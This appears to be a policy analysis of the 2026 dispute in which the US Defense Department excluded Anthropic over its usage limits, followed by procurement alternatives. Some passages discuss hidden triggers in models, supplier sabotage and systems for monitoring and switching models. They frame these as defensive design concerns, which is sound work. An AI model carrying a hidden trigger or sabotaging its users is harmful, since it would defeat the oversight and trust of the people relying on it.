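The penalty could have frightened rivals into weakening their limits only if they already had some. According to Hegseth, the department's other vendors had never raised concerns like Anthropic's. If he was right, these companies were already willing to accept the department's terms, so their later agreements are little evidence of the exclusion's effect.

OpenAI is the most informative case because it published some of its contract language. It knew what Hegseth had threatened, yet it tightened its limits after its initial agreement, when a frightened company would have loosened them. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, describes OpenAI as "seemingly agreeing to terms Anthropic had rejected" within hours of the talks collapsing, which by itself looks like deterrence. Over the next few days, however, OpenAI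 negotiated a stricter clause on surveillance, and in July it published principles for its military work.

OpenAI also had unusually strong bargaining power. The department had just cut off the only leading developer with long experience on its classified networks and needed a replacement during a war, so it had good reason to accept an amendment. A developer that asks for the same clause when the department is under less pressure and has several approved competitors to choose from may be refused.

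The other agreements are less informative. The eight companies that signed by May accepted "lawful operational use", but without their earlier drafts, outsiders can't tell whether any of them made concessions. Google had loosened its policy on military AI a year before the dispute, which suggests that competition and politics were already pushing developers to relax their restrictions.

### Who spoke and who stayed quiet

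More than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic on 9 March, hours after the company sued. They warned that punishing a leading American developer would damage the country's "industrial and scientific competitiveness" (quoted in Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*). They also told the California court that the government's actions threatened to "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand how AI could cause a catastrophe.

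The people warning of silence were speaking openly, which is slightly at odds with their warning. Nearly 900 employees of the two companies also signed an open letter urging their leaders to refuse government requests to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous lethal targeting. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon deal. Nolan reports her saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

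The brief's signatories are a poor sample for measuring how many people stayed silent, since anyone too worried to sign is missing from the list. Irpan (2026) explains his own decision in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*. He thought the department was entitled to end the contract but called the designation "irrational and way too big of an overreach". He considered the possible harm to his career, expected it to be small and signed. A colleague who was on a temporary visa or hoped to work for the government might have weighed the same risk and decided not to sign.

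Companies were more cautious than their staff. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, but its chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up in a meeting with Hegseth, according to a Semafor report cited in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026). Microsoft, however, filed a brief in its own name on 10 March supporting Anthropic's request for a temporary restraining order (Microsoft, 2026).

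Seven weeks later, the department announced classified agreements with Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft. Microsoft's brief evidently did not disqualify it, which suggests that public disagreement does not always bring a penalty. But the military depends heavily on both companies' products, and a developer that officials could replace more easily might not want to risk disagreeing publicly.

By the summer, lab researchers were still warning about AI in public, though cautiously. A July letter called on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Fortune (2026) called its wording "notably careful and slightly vague" and suggested that the signatories may have had the regulatory environment in mind. That is the reporter's guess, and letters that many people must agree on are often vague anyway.

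Judge Lin found that the government's actions had chilled speech, but the legal test did not require her to identify anyone who had stopped speaking. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and Lin relied on evidence of harm to Anthropic and on the fears that employees and trade associations described. No published survey compares what developers said about risk before and after February. The evidence that people feared speaking is therefore stronger than the evidence that they generally stopped.

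### Companies that may leave the defence market

A developer that dislikes the government's terms but doesn't want to risk refusing them can stop selling to the government. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four technology trade associations predicted that their members would "rationally recalculate" whether government work was worth the business risk.

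Their argument is partly about how the government buys software. Since 1994 Congress has told agencies to prefer commercial products where practicable, largely on the seller's ordinary terms, because this saves time and the cost of custom development. A company that fears a designation over those terms will want its lawyers to negotiate each one in advance. This is the more favourable lesson, but following it would give up some of the speed Congress wanted and would be hardest for small companies, which have the fewest lawyers.

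The associations also described problems for companies that had no dispute with the department. A contractor had to find out whether Claude was involved in any part of its work on a defence contract, including code that Claude had helped write months earlier and that nobody could now identify. The department gave contractors up to 180 days to certify compliance, but the associations said officials were demanding it within days or weeks. Some members expected rebuilding a product with another model to take at least six months. Cloud companies did not know whether Hegseth's order allowed them to keep hosting Claude for customers with no connection to the government.

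These experiences give contractors a reason to avoid any developer that might quarrel with the department next. If they do, a developer that sets limits on use could lose customers before the government acts against it, and it might never learn why.

The associations represent the industry, so they had an interest in stressing the damage. They named no member that had stopped selling to the government, and the largest AI and cloud companies kept selling, since they signed the May agreements. But a start-up that decides never to bid would not appear in any list of contracts, so this effect could be real but very hard to measure.

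### What Anthropic's investors wanted

Investors can pass government pressure on to a developer by telling its managers to give in. Mathews interviewed six people who had invested in Anthropic, and they disagreed with one another. Jacques Tohme of the firm Amerocap said he "did not agree" with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected its views on weapons and surveillance but thought it had to be realistic about adversaries that accept fewer constraints. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help Anthropic, and said the company had done the right thing even if the dispute turned out not to help.

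Anthropic had about 270 smaller investors at the time, so six interviews cannot show what most of them thought. Larger investors mattered more, and two of them, Lightspeed and Iconiq, contacted other investors to explore a solution. It is unclear from the report whether they wanted Anthropic to change its terms.

Another group of investors supported Anthropic in court. The law firm Norton Law filed a brief for the Freedom Economy Business Association and what Chambers calls "values-led investors", arguing that the department had exceeded its legal authority. The D.C. Circuit's docket lists the Nathan Cummings Foundation, Mission Driven Finance and the American Federation of Teachers, a trade union, among the signatories. These groups choose investments partly on ethical grounds. Their support shows that a developer that sets limits on military use can find sympathetic investors, but it is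 weak evidence that the pension funds and banks that provide most capital would also invest.

### Lost contracts and rising revenue

Anthropic's direct loss was small, since its military agreement came to roughly 1% of annual revenue, according to a Bloomberg estimate that Mathews cites. The company worried much more about customers who also worked for the government. More than a hundred businesses contacted it with what it called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". The partner that dropped Claude for its Food and Drug Administration work had a multimillion-dollar annual contract with Anthropic.

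Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that if the measures took full effect, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue. This was the company's own forecast, made while it was seeking relief from the court. In April, the judges in Washington called the financial risk "relatively contained".

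Anthropic's subsequent growth seems to support the judges. Its reported annualised revenue, which scales up recent sales to a full year, rose from $14 billion in February to over $65 billion by the end of July. Reuters reported the later figure in August, citing a single source.

The exclusion may still have harmed Anthropic. Measuring the harm would require knowing what the company would have earned without it. If Anthropic would otherwise have reached $68 billion, the exclusion cost it $3 billion a year, but the published figures would not show that loss.

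The widest measures were also in force for only 27 days before Lin suspended them on 26 March. She wrote that her order had limited their immediate effects. Most of the growth therefore happened while contractors were free to use Claude in their civilian business and other agencies could buy it. This growth shows that Anthropic could prosper under the Section 4713 designation alone, but it is much weaker evidence of how the company would have fared under Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings.

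Demand for AI was rising so fast that it could have hidden a large loss. Clubic reported in May that, according to Amodei, Anthropic's revenue and usage had grown in the first quarter at a pace equal to about 80-fold a year, while the company had planned capacity for tenfold growth. A company with more demand than it can serve can sell a departing customer's computing capacity to someone else.

The dispute also brought Anthropic customers. Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Android's stores in the days after OpenAI's deal, and Anthropic said it had record sign-ups the following Monday. Other developers could see that the public sometimes rewards a company for keeping its limits, which offsets part of the penalty. The next company to refuse may get less attention because the story will no longer be new.

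Developers' incentives depend more on what they expect to lose than on what Anthropic actually lost. In March, they saw a threat that could cost billions of dollars and did not know how the courts would rule. By August, they also knew that a company with Anthropic's resources could survive, which should make the threat less frightening to OpenAI or Google but would reassure a small company much less.

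### Why a smaller developer might fare worse

A hypothetical start-up earns $40 million a year, half of it from companies that also work for the military. It spends $45 million a year and has $15 million in the bank, so its money would last three years. If exclusion drives those customers away, it loses $25 million a year and runs out of money in about seven months. Anthropic waited six months for its final ruling in California. A start-up that waited as long would have about a month of money left when it won, not counting legal fees.

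Anthropic had recently raised $30 billion, so it could pay for two lawsuits at once and wait for the results. It also had outside support. According to the D.C. Circuit's docket, groups including former judges and Catholic theologians filed 15 briefs supporting it on 22 April alone. A little-known company with an equally good legal case might have nobody to write a brief for it.

A court victory like Anthropic's would also help a firm less if it sold mainly to the military. Lin's orders protected Anthropic's civilian and private sales, which were most of its business, while the Section 4713 designation stayed in force. A start-up that makes software for intelligence analysts could win the same ruling in California and still have almost no customers.

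Such a firm would have good reason to accept the department's terms at the first meeting. If deterrence works anywhere, it probably works best on small defence companies, whose contracts and dropped objections the public is least likely to see.

### Google's withdrawal from Project Maven and its return

A developer can avoid the problem by refusing military work from the start. Some people who worry about AI safety recommend this, as do others who oppose all military AI. Google tried a limited version.

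In 2018 Google was helping to analyse drone footage with AI for Project Maven, the programme behind today's Maven Smart System. Thousands of its employees signed a letter arguing that the company should not be in the business of war, and some resigned. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, supported them and asked Google to commit not to develop military technology. Google decided not to renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms, but said it would continue other work with the armed forces.

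Google's withdrawal did not stop Maven. Nolan reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the analysis of drone footage, and Palantir became the main contractor for the platform. Google's contract was worth an estimated $9 million, while Maven received $221 million in the 2020 budget year. The department did not exclude Google for leaving, so the company lost little by withdrawing.

In February 2025, Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles, less than seven years after adopting them. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should work with governments to support national security. Google's agreement with the Pentagon followed five months later. A company's promise to stay out of weapons work offers the public limited protection, because its managers can withdraw it when competition or politics changes.

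Employees' demands also changed. In 2018, Google's staff wanted the company to leave the project. In the 2026 letter, employees asked OpenAI and Google to refuse only the two uses that Anthropic had refused, not all military work. The 2018 campaign had opposed one small contract, but by 2026 the companies were already selling to the Pentagon, and employees may have thought complete withdrawal was unrealistic.

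### Should careful developers stay out of defence work?

A developer can have reasons to refuse military work even if its refusal does not stop the military from using AI. Refusing all such work keeps the developer's own people and research out of weapons and avoids dependence on a customer that may later demand more. A complete refusal is also easier to understand and check than a policy with two exceptions, particularly when the supplier cannot see how the military uses its model. After the Minab strike, a company that had never supplied the military would not have had to ask whether its model had played any part.

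Another concern is that if a developer known for caution sells to the military, officials and the public may assume that its model is safe for whatever the military does with it. The developer's reputation would then add credibility to operations it knows nothing about.

The usual argument for taking part is that careful developers make military systems safer. They know how their models fail, they can warn commanders against unsuitable uses, and their competitors may copy their precautions. If they leave, the military will still buy AI, perhaps from companies that check less thoroughly for problems. On this view, a developer that abstains avoids complicity but leaves soldiers and civilians with worse systems.

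Some evidence supports the claim that careful developers pass on useful warnings. On 15 January Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of Anthropic's proposed guardrails, based on its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". If Anthropic had stayed away from military work, the department would have missed a warning, assuming the concerns were sound and no other vendor had raised them.

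The evidence that such warnings change military systems is much weaker. The department rejected Anthropic's two limits, declined its offer of joint research on reliability and replaced its model. No published study compares systems that use a safety-focused developer's model with other systems on errors, civilian casualties or test results. The department has also not identified a weapon or targeting tool that it redesigned because a supplier objected. Classified examples may exist, but when a developer justifies military work by its good influence, outsiders have to take that influence on trust.

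Cybersecurity offers a better example. Before releasing Mythos, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that Anthropic had also committed substantial resources to securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers. Finding and repairing a flaw before an attacker uses it clearly improves safety. The example does not carry over to choosing targets, where success is harder to define and a mistake can kill people, but it shows that a developer can help the armed forces without taking on every kind of military work.

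Both sides' arguments are weaker because the military can easily replace suppliers. Google's departure did not stop Maven, and Anthropic's participation did not give it lasting influence over how the military uses AI. A developer that expects a competitor to take its place has to decide whether a few years of better advice and testing justify its involvement in the operations that follow. That depends partly on how much better its model is than the competitor's, and partly on moral views about complicity.

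Exclusion makes it riskier for a developer to supply a model with limits on its use, a risk that Google did not face in 2018. The developer can still accept the department's terms or stay away. Developers with the most doubts about their own models have the strongest reason to stay away, and if they do, the department loses the chance to hear those doubts while it is still designing its systems.

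## Alternatives to exclusion and how a procurement decision could be made

An official who is concerned about a supplier's limits has many options to try before barring the company by name. The supply chain statutes require the government to rule out less intrusive measures before excluding a supplier, and a measure aimed at the specific concern will usually do less harm than losing the supplier. The table lists the options from the mildest to compulsion, which keeps the supplier but overrides its consent.

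| Measure | Concern it meets | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Precise definitions in the contract | Commanders cannot tell what the supplier permits | Real disagreement about a use |
| Acceptance tests for refusals | The model may decline ordinary military work | Hidden behaviour with a rare trigger |
| Guaranteed access to an installed version | The supplier may withdraw or switch off the model | The copy grows old |
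| Systems that can switch models | The military depends on one supplier | Wrong answers that nobody notices |
| A bar limited to certain tasks | Critical work may run into a limit | Tasks overlap |
| Non-renewal with an orderly handover | The agency no longer wants to deal with the supplier | The agency loses the product |
| Compulsion under the Defense Production Act | The military needs a product that the supplier will not sell on its terms | Doubtful legality and an unwilling supplier |

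### Definitions and acceptance tests

A contract could use the weapons categories in Directive 3000.09. It might forbid using the model to select and attack targets without a human decision, except in operator-supervised defence against incoming missiles or drones. An officer facing a drone swarm would then have permission under the contract and would not need to call the supplier.

A surveillance limit needs more drafting because the parties would have to agree on how many people must be monitored for surveillance to count as "mass", whether purchased data counts, and what analysts may do with a foreign dataset that also contains Americans. They could also agree on a dispute procedure in which the supplier sends its objection to a named officer, the department keeps using the model in the meantime, and a court settles the matter later if necessary. This would address the department's fear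 that the supplier could exercise a veto during an operation.

Better wording cannot resolve a disagreement between two sides that want different things. If the department wants a weapon that picks its own targets and the supplier refuses, a precise definition only reveals the refusal sooner, which is still useful if it happens before engineers build the model into a system.

Acceptance tests address unintended refusals. The contract would list the kinds of request that matter, the number of tests for each and the highest refusal rate the department will tolerate. As a guide, if a model refuses none of 3,000 representative requests, its true refusal rate is probably no higher than about 0.1%. Each new version would also have to pass, and if one failed, the department could keep the old version while the supplier fixed the new one. The department should keep its test prompts secret so that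 nobody can train a model to pass them.

Military buyers may need more guidance on buying AI than the rules now give them. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed an imaginary AI purchase and an ordinary software purchase through the planning documents that the Pentagon's software acquisition process requires, and rated the guidance for each decision as explicit, partial or absent. The process covered modular delivery and general cybersecurity well, but gave weak or no guidance on tracing a model's origins, deciding when to retrain it and managing a decline in its performance. Much of the advice on AI was in supplementary documents. Lugo and Davis conclude that each programme office has to interpret these documents for itself, with inconsistent results. Two offices could therefore test the same model and reach different conclusions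 about its supplier.

### Guaranteed access to an installed version

A department that fears a supplier will stop supplying it can buy the right to keep using its copy of the model. The licence might run for three years after the last delivery, even if the parties are in dispute, and require the supplier to give a year's notice before it stops offering new versions. If the model runs in the supplier's data centre, the department has no copy and would need a further promise. The supplier could agree to deposit the model's weights with a trusted third party, which would release them to the department if the supplier went bankrupt or cut off the service.

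With Claude Gov, the department already had much of the physical control that Grogan recommends. The main thing it lacked was a legal promise that the licence would continue after a dispute. The contract would also have to say whether the usage limits still apply during that period, and a supplier will probably insist that they do.

The arrangement allows time to find a replacement, but it does little for a military that needs the newest model every few months. Developers may also resist giving their model weights to anyone else because they fear theft.

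### Systems that can switch models

Wei and Shu offer the most developed plan for reducing dependence on a supplier. It starts from "decision sovereignty", which means that the state keeps control of six things: which outputs may inform which actions, which model gets which task, which version is in use, what limits apply to its use, what the system logs, and who approves the final action. Staff can give up some of that control by slowly adapting their habits to what the dominant model does well.

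One design uses the supplier's model in a single layer of a system that the state otherwise owns. For example, an analyst might ask the system for a summary of 500 intercepted messages.

1. The input layer records where the messages came from and how reliable each source is.
2. A commercial model writes the summary. In this case it refuses.
3. The state's own routing software notices the refusal and sends the request to a second model. It converts both models' answers to a common format, so the rest of the system does not depend on either one.
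4. A review layer applies the department's rules, such as sending any summary that names an American to a lawyer.
5. An authorised person decides whether to act on the summary. The model cannot start an action itself.
6. The system logs the model, version, prompt and decision, so that investigators can trace an error and engineers can go back to an earlier version.

The design must also include plans for working without any suitable model, which Wei and Shu call degraded modes. In the example, analysts might read the 50 most urgent messages themselves.

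This design would have helped the department in 2026, when moving its classified work off Claude took about seven months. It also makes the supplier's attitude less important, since a company has little leverage over a customer who can replace it in a day. But the design is untested, and the paper leaves out its inner workings as trade secrets, so other engineers cannot check whether it works as promised. Shu is affiliated with an institute named after the design, the Energetic Paradigm, which is another reason to want independent tests.

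Routing software also gives a state less control over refusals than promised in the plan. A state can write its own rules around a model, but it cannot remove a refusal that the developer trained into the weights. It can only try another model, and if every approved model refuses, the request fails.

Keeping a second model ready costs money for tests, connections and training. Suppose this costs $3 million a year for a large intelligence system, and an unplanned change of supplier would cost $40 million without a standby and $10 million with one. The standby would save $30 million each time the department needed it, so it would pay for itself if the chance of needing it in a given year were above 10% (3 ÷ 30). That chance includes bankruptcies, price rises and bad updates as well as disputes over use. A standby will rarely be worth the expense for a small office tool that staff can replace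 in a week.

### Barring certain tasks, or letting the contract end

If a supplier's limits on use affect only some work, the department can exclude the supplier from that work alone. For example, it could require that no model in a missile-warning system carry a contractual limit on missile defence, and apply the rule to every bidder. Prime contractors would have to secure the same terms from the developers whose models they use. Anthropic could still sell Claude for translation or code review. No one would have to call the supplier dangerous, because the rule would apply to a function rather than a named company.

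Tasks do not always stay separate. A tool that predicts fuel needs may later feed its output to a system that plans strikes, and staff may not notice the change. Someone has to check whether the use is still permitted whenever engineers connect two systems.

An agency that has lost all confidence in a supplier can let the contract expire. Anthropic's two-year agreement dated from July 2025, so without renewal it would have expired in the summer of 2027. Most government contracts also let the agency end them early for its own convenience and pay for the work done. In a good handover, the agency would run the old and new models side by side on real work, base the timetable on the hardest system to convert, and require the supplier to help, which Anthropic had offered to do. The military would lose the product, as it did under the designation, but contractors could keep using it in their private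 business, and the government would not have to prove that the company was a threat.

### What the Defense Production Act permits

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President impose priority orders on companies. According to Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026), the government must pay for these orders, companies can challenge them in court, and the law does not typically let officials dictate every aspect of a product's design. The Act also contains a broader power to allocate materials, services and facilities, which the government has barely used since the Korean War, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Congress grants most of the Act's powers for limited periods, so an official would first have to check that they are in force.

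Lawfare, a publication on national security law, pointed out that Hegseth's threat to use the Act could have meant two things. The government might require Anthropic to supply the same model without the contractual limits, or to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain requests.

The government has a better case for the first demand. Anthropic already sells the model, the Act's language is broad, and the law normally covers orders for existing products. Anthropic could answer that a model without usage limits is a different product that it has never offered. Commerce Department rules also let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the company's regularly established terms of sale, and every military version of Anthropic's policy had contained the two limits. The government might reply that this exception covers terms such as price and payment, not how the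 military uses what it buys.

Retraining looks much more like making something new. The government could point to the Act's definition of services, which includes developing critical technology. But courts often want clear language from Congress before they accept a sweeping new use of an old law. Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* quotes Joel Dodge, an expert on the Act, as saying that either demand would be "without precedent under the history of the DPA".

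Critics also saw a contradiction in the ultimatum, which presented the Act and the supply chain label as alternatives. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that Anthropic could not be both a danger to expel and indispensable to the military, and concluded that the threats were a negotiating tactic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took the threat to use the Act as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage, since using it would have treated the company as essential to national security.

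The two ideas are compatible in principle, since a military may depend on a supplier it distrusts and might reasonably compel deliveries while it builds a replacement. This defence is weak for retraining, because the government would be ordering the people it fears will sabotage the model to rebuild it. Compelling new contract terms for an installed copy would be safer, since Anthropic cannot alter that copy. It would also achieve less, because the order would give the department legal permission but would not remove any refusals trained into the model.

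A later Lawfare article observed that the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favour of the designation by 27 February. The article accepted that Claude gave some real cause for concern about the supplier's reliability, but found serious legal faults in how Hegseth and Trump responded. The threat also lost the administration some goodwill in Congress. *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* objected that lawmakers had passed the Act to mobilise the country's resources in emergencies. Senator Elizabeth Warren is the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which handles the Act's renewal.

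### The federal contract clause of 2026

While the Pentagon was in dispute with Anthropic, the General Services Administration (GSA) tried to write standard terms for AI bought through its own contracts. Its first draft appeared on 6 March, a week after Trump's order. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract and overridden the supplier's commercial terms.

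The draft also said that a system must not refuse to answer because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model. GSA thus separated two demands that Hegseth's threat had combined. A supplier would have had to give up its policy restrictions but could have kept the refusals trained into the model's weights.

The same nine-page draft also contained several of the milder measures. The government could run its own secret tests on the working system at any time. Suppliers had to use open data formats so that agencies could move to a competitor, and make reasonable efforts to give the agency 30 days with a major new version before retiring the old one. The parties could also agree to revise the licence in an individual order, so even under this strict draft a supplier could set limits if a particular agency accepted them.

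Industry objected to the draft's breadth. On 19 March GSA left the clause out of its next contract update and gave companies until 3 April to comment, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). A second draft followed on 17 June. It replaced the licence for any lawful purpose with one "strictly limited" to the purposes and scope of the contract or order, according to the law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). A supplier that agreed to help with housing statistics would no longer also be licensing its model for police surveillance. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that the draft required the agency to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause.

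GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the clause applies only when a language model is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes into or comes out of that model. It still overrides conflicting commercial agreements. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* does not list a return to the March licence among the final changes. It reports that agencies keep the right to test the model and may now suspend its use at any time. Suppliers must give notice within seven days of a material change that significantly weakens the model's safeguards or performance.

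The right to suspend is a useful middle course between tolerating a fault and banning a company, but the final wording does not require the agency to lift the suspension once the supplier fixes the fault. The clause is for now a departure from GSA's normal regulations, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. It governs GSA's contracts and does not replace the "any lawful use" term in the Pentagon's.

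### Five questions for an official

An official could work through the following questions in order. The early ones are cheap to answer and will settle many purchases.

1. Does the limit touch this task? The official compares the supplier's terms with the work, including work likely to arise during the contract. If they don't overlap, she treats the supplier like any other bidder.
2. Can the department test the risk? Prompts can measure refusals, and engineers can establish whether the supplier has access to a running model. A hidden trigger is much harder to find, so the answer depends on how much damage one could do in this system.
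3. Is there a substitute? Another model must be good enough at the particular job and have approval for the network. A high score on a public test is not enough.
4. What would switching cost, now and later? The sum includes new tests, retraining of staff and poorer work during the change.
5. Does a narrower measure suffice? The official goes through the measures in order of severity and writes down why each one would fail before moving to the next.

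Someone other than the person negotiating with the supplier should answer the second question. In Anthropic's case, Under Secretary Michael did both jobs, which made it hard to tell a security judgement from frustration over a deal.

A Pentagon contracting officer could not follow this procedure today unless the Secretary allowed exceptions to the January memorandum. The memorandum requires every AI contract to permit "any lawful use", so a supplier that limits how its AI is used is ruled out before anyone considers whether those limits matter to the job.

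The three purchases below are hypothetical, and in each the best bid comes from a supplier with Anthropic's two limits.

| | Logistics assistant | Intelligence analysis | Autonomous drone control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the limit touch the task? | No | In part | Yes, directly |
| Can the department test the risk? | Yes | Refusals yes, hidden triggers only in part | Yes for performance, but the limit remains |
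| Is there a substitute? | Several | A few | Depends on the design |
| What would switching cost? | Little | A great deal | Little before development starts |
| Sufficient measure | Ordinary contract and acceptance test | Clear terms, an installed copy and a standby model | Choose another supplier for this task |

### A logistics assistant

The Army wants a tool that forecasts which spare parts its depots will need and drafts the orders. It will run on an unclassified network, and a clerk will approve each order.

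Neither limit applies to forecasting demand for truck tyres. An official might ask whether either limit covers forecasting demand for autonomous drone batteries, and should get the supplier's answer in writing, but supplying a unit is different from choosing its targets. Testers can measure how often the model refuses by trying several thousand typical requests. If it refuses one in a thousand, a clerk can fill in that form by hand.

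Several companies could do this work, and switching between them might take a few weeks. The Army should therefore buy the best tool at the best price. Excluding the supplier would give the depots worse forecasts without protecting anyone from autonomous weapons.

### Intelligence analysis on a classified network

A combatant command wants a model to summarise intercepted messages and compare them with satellite images. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, so they cover most of this work. Two parts are less certain, because some foreign files contain Americans' messages and the command may later want to add purchased location data that covers people in the United States.

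The contract should say how analysts may handle Americans who appear in a foreign file, and the testers should include such files in their prompts. The command also has to decide whether it intends to work with bulk purchased data on Americans. If it does, and its lawyers approve, it can send those requests to a model whose supplier permits them.

A missed warning could lead to deaths, so a hidden trigger matters far more here than in a depot. The command can compare two models' summaries of a sample of important messages and have analysts look into the differences. This protects against a defect in either supplier's model, though it will not catch every fault.

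Switching suppliers would be slow and expensive, as Maven showed, so a backup is worth paying for. The command could accept the supplier if it installed a copy of the model that the supplier cannot access, secured the right to keep using it after a dispute, and connected a second model from the start. If no second model were approved for the network, as was nearly the case at the start of 2026, the official would have a stronger reason to withhold the most critical tasks from the supplier's model until one was.

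### Control software for autonomous drones

The Navy wants drones that search an area for an hour and attack any missile launcher they find, without anyone approving each target. The supplier's weapons limit forbids this. The official can stop at the first question and buy from someone else, because tests and clever wording won't change the supplier's refusal.

The Navy should state the requirement in its invitation to bid, so that companies whose limits conflict with it know not to apply. It should also make the prime contractor confirm that no component carries such a limit. The remaining bidders still have to pass the trials in Directive 3000.09, since a supplier's willingness to sell doesn't show that its model can distinguish a launcher from a fuel truck. A smaller image-recognition program may do the job better than a language model.

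The answer would change if an operator selected every target and the software only flew the drone there, because the limit on fully autonomous weapons would not apply. The official would then move to the other questions, and would need to know whether the supplier also objects to what it calls weapons development. Neither design would give the Navy a reason to remove the same company's model from the Army's depots.

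### Where officials would still disagree

Two careful officials could answer the questions with the same evidence and still choose differently for the intelligence system. One might see an open dispute with the supplier as a warning of sabotage, while the other might see it as a sign of honesty. Neither can settle the disagreement by pointing to a count of past sabotage by AI suppliers.

Officials may disagree about uniform terms. An official who runs many purchasing offices might accept a somewhat worse model to have the same terms everywhere, but one responsible for a single difficult mission probably would not.

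People disagree about the surveillance limit for another reason. Those who think the law already protects Americans well enough will see it as a restriction with no benefit, while those troubled by the purchase of location data may count it in the supplier's favour. However, a contracting officer has no mandate to set privacy policy through the choice of vendor.

The hardest judgement concerns uses that nobody has planned yet. A command that buys an analysis tool today may want to connect it to weapons in three years. An official who thinks this likely could reject the supplier now, while switching is cheap. Another official could buy the better tool, pay for the standby and deal with the limit if the new task arises. The choice depends on how fast the military expects to hand decisions to machines, and in late 2026 the department was still revising its rules on this.
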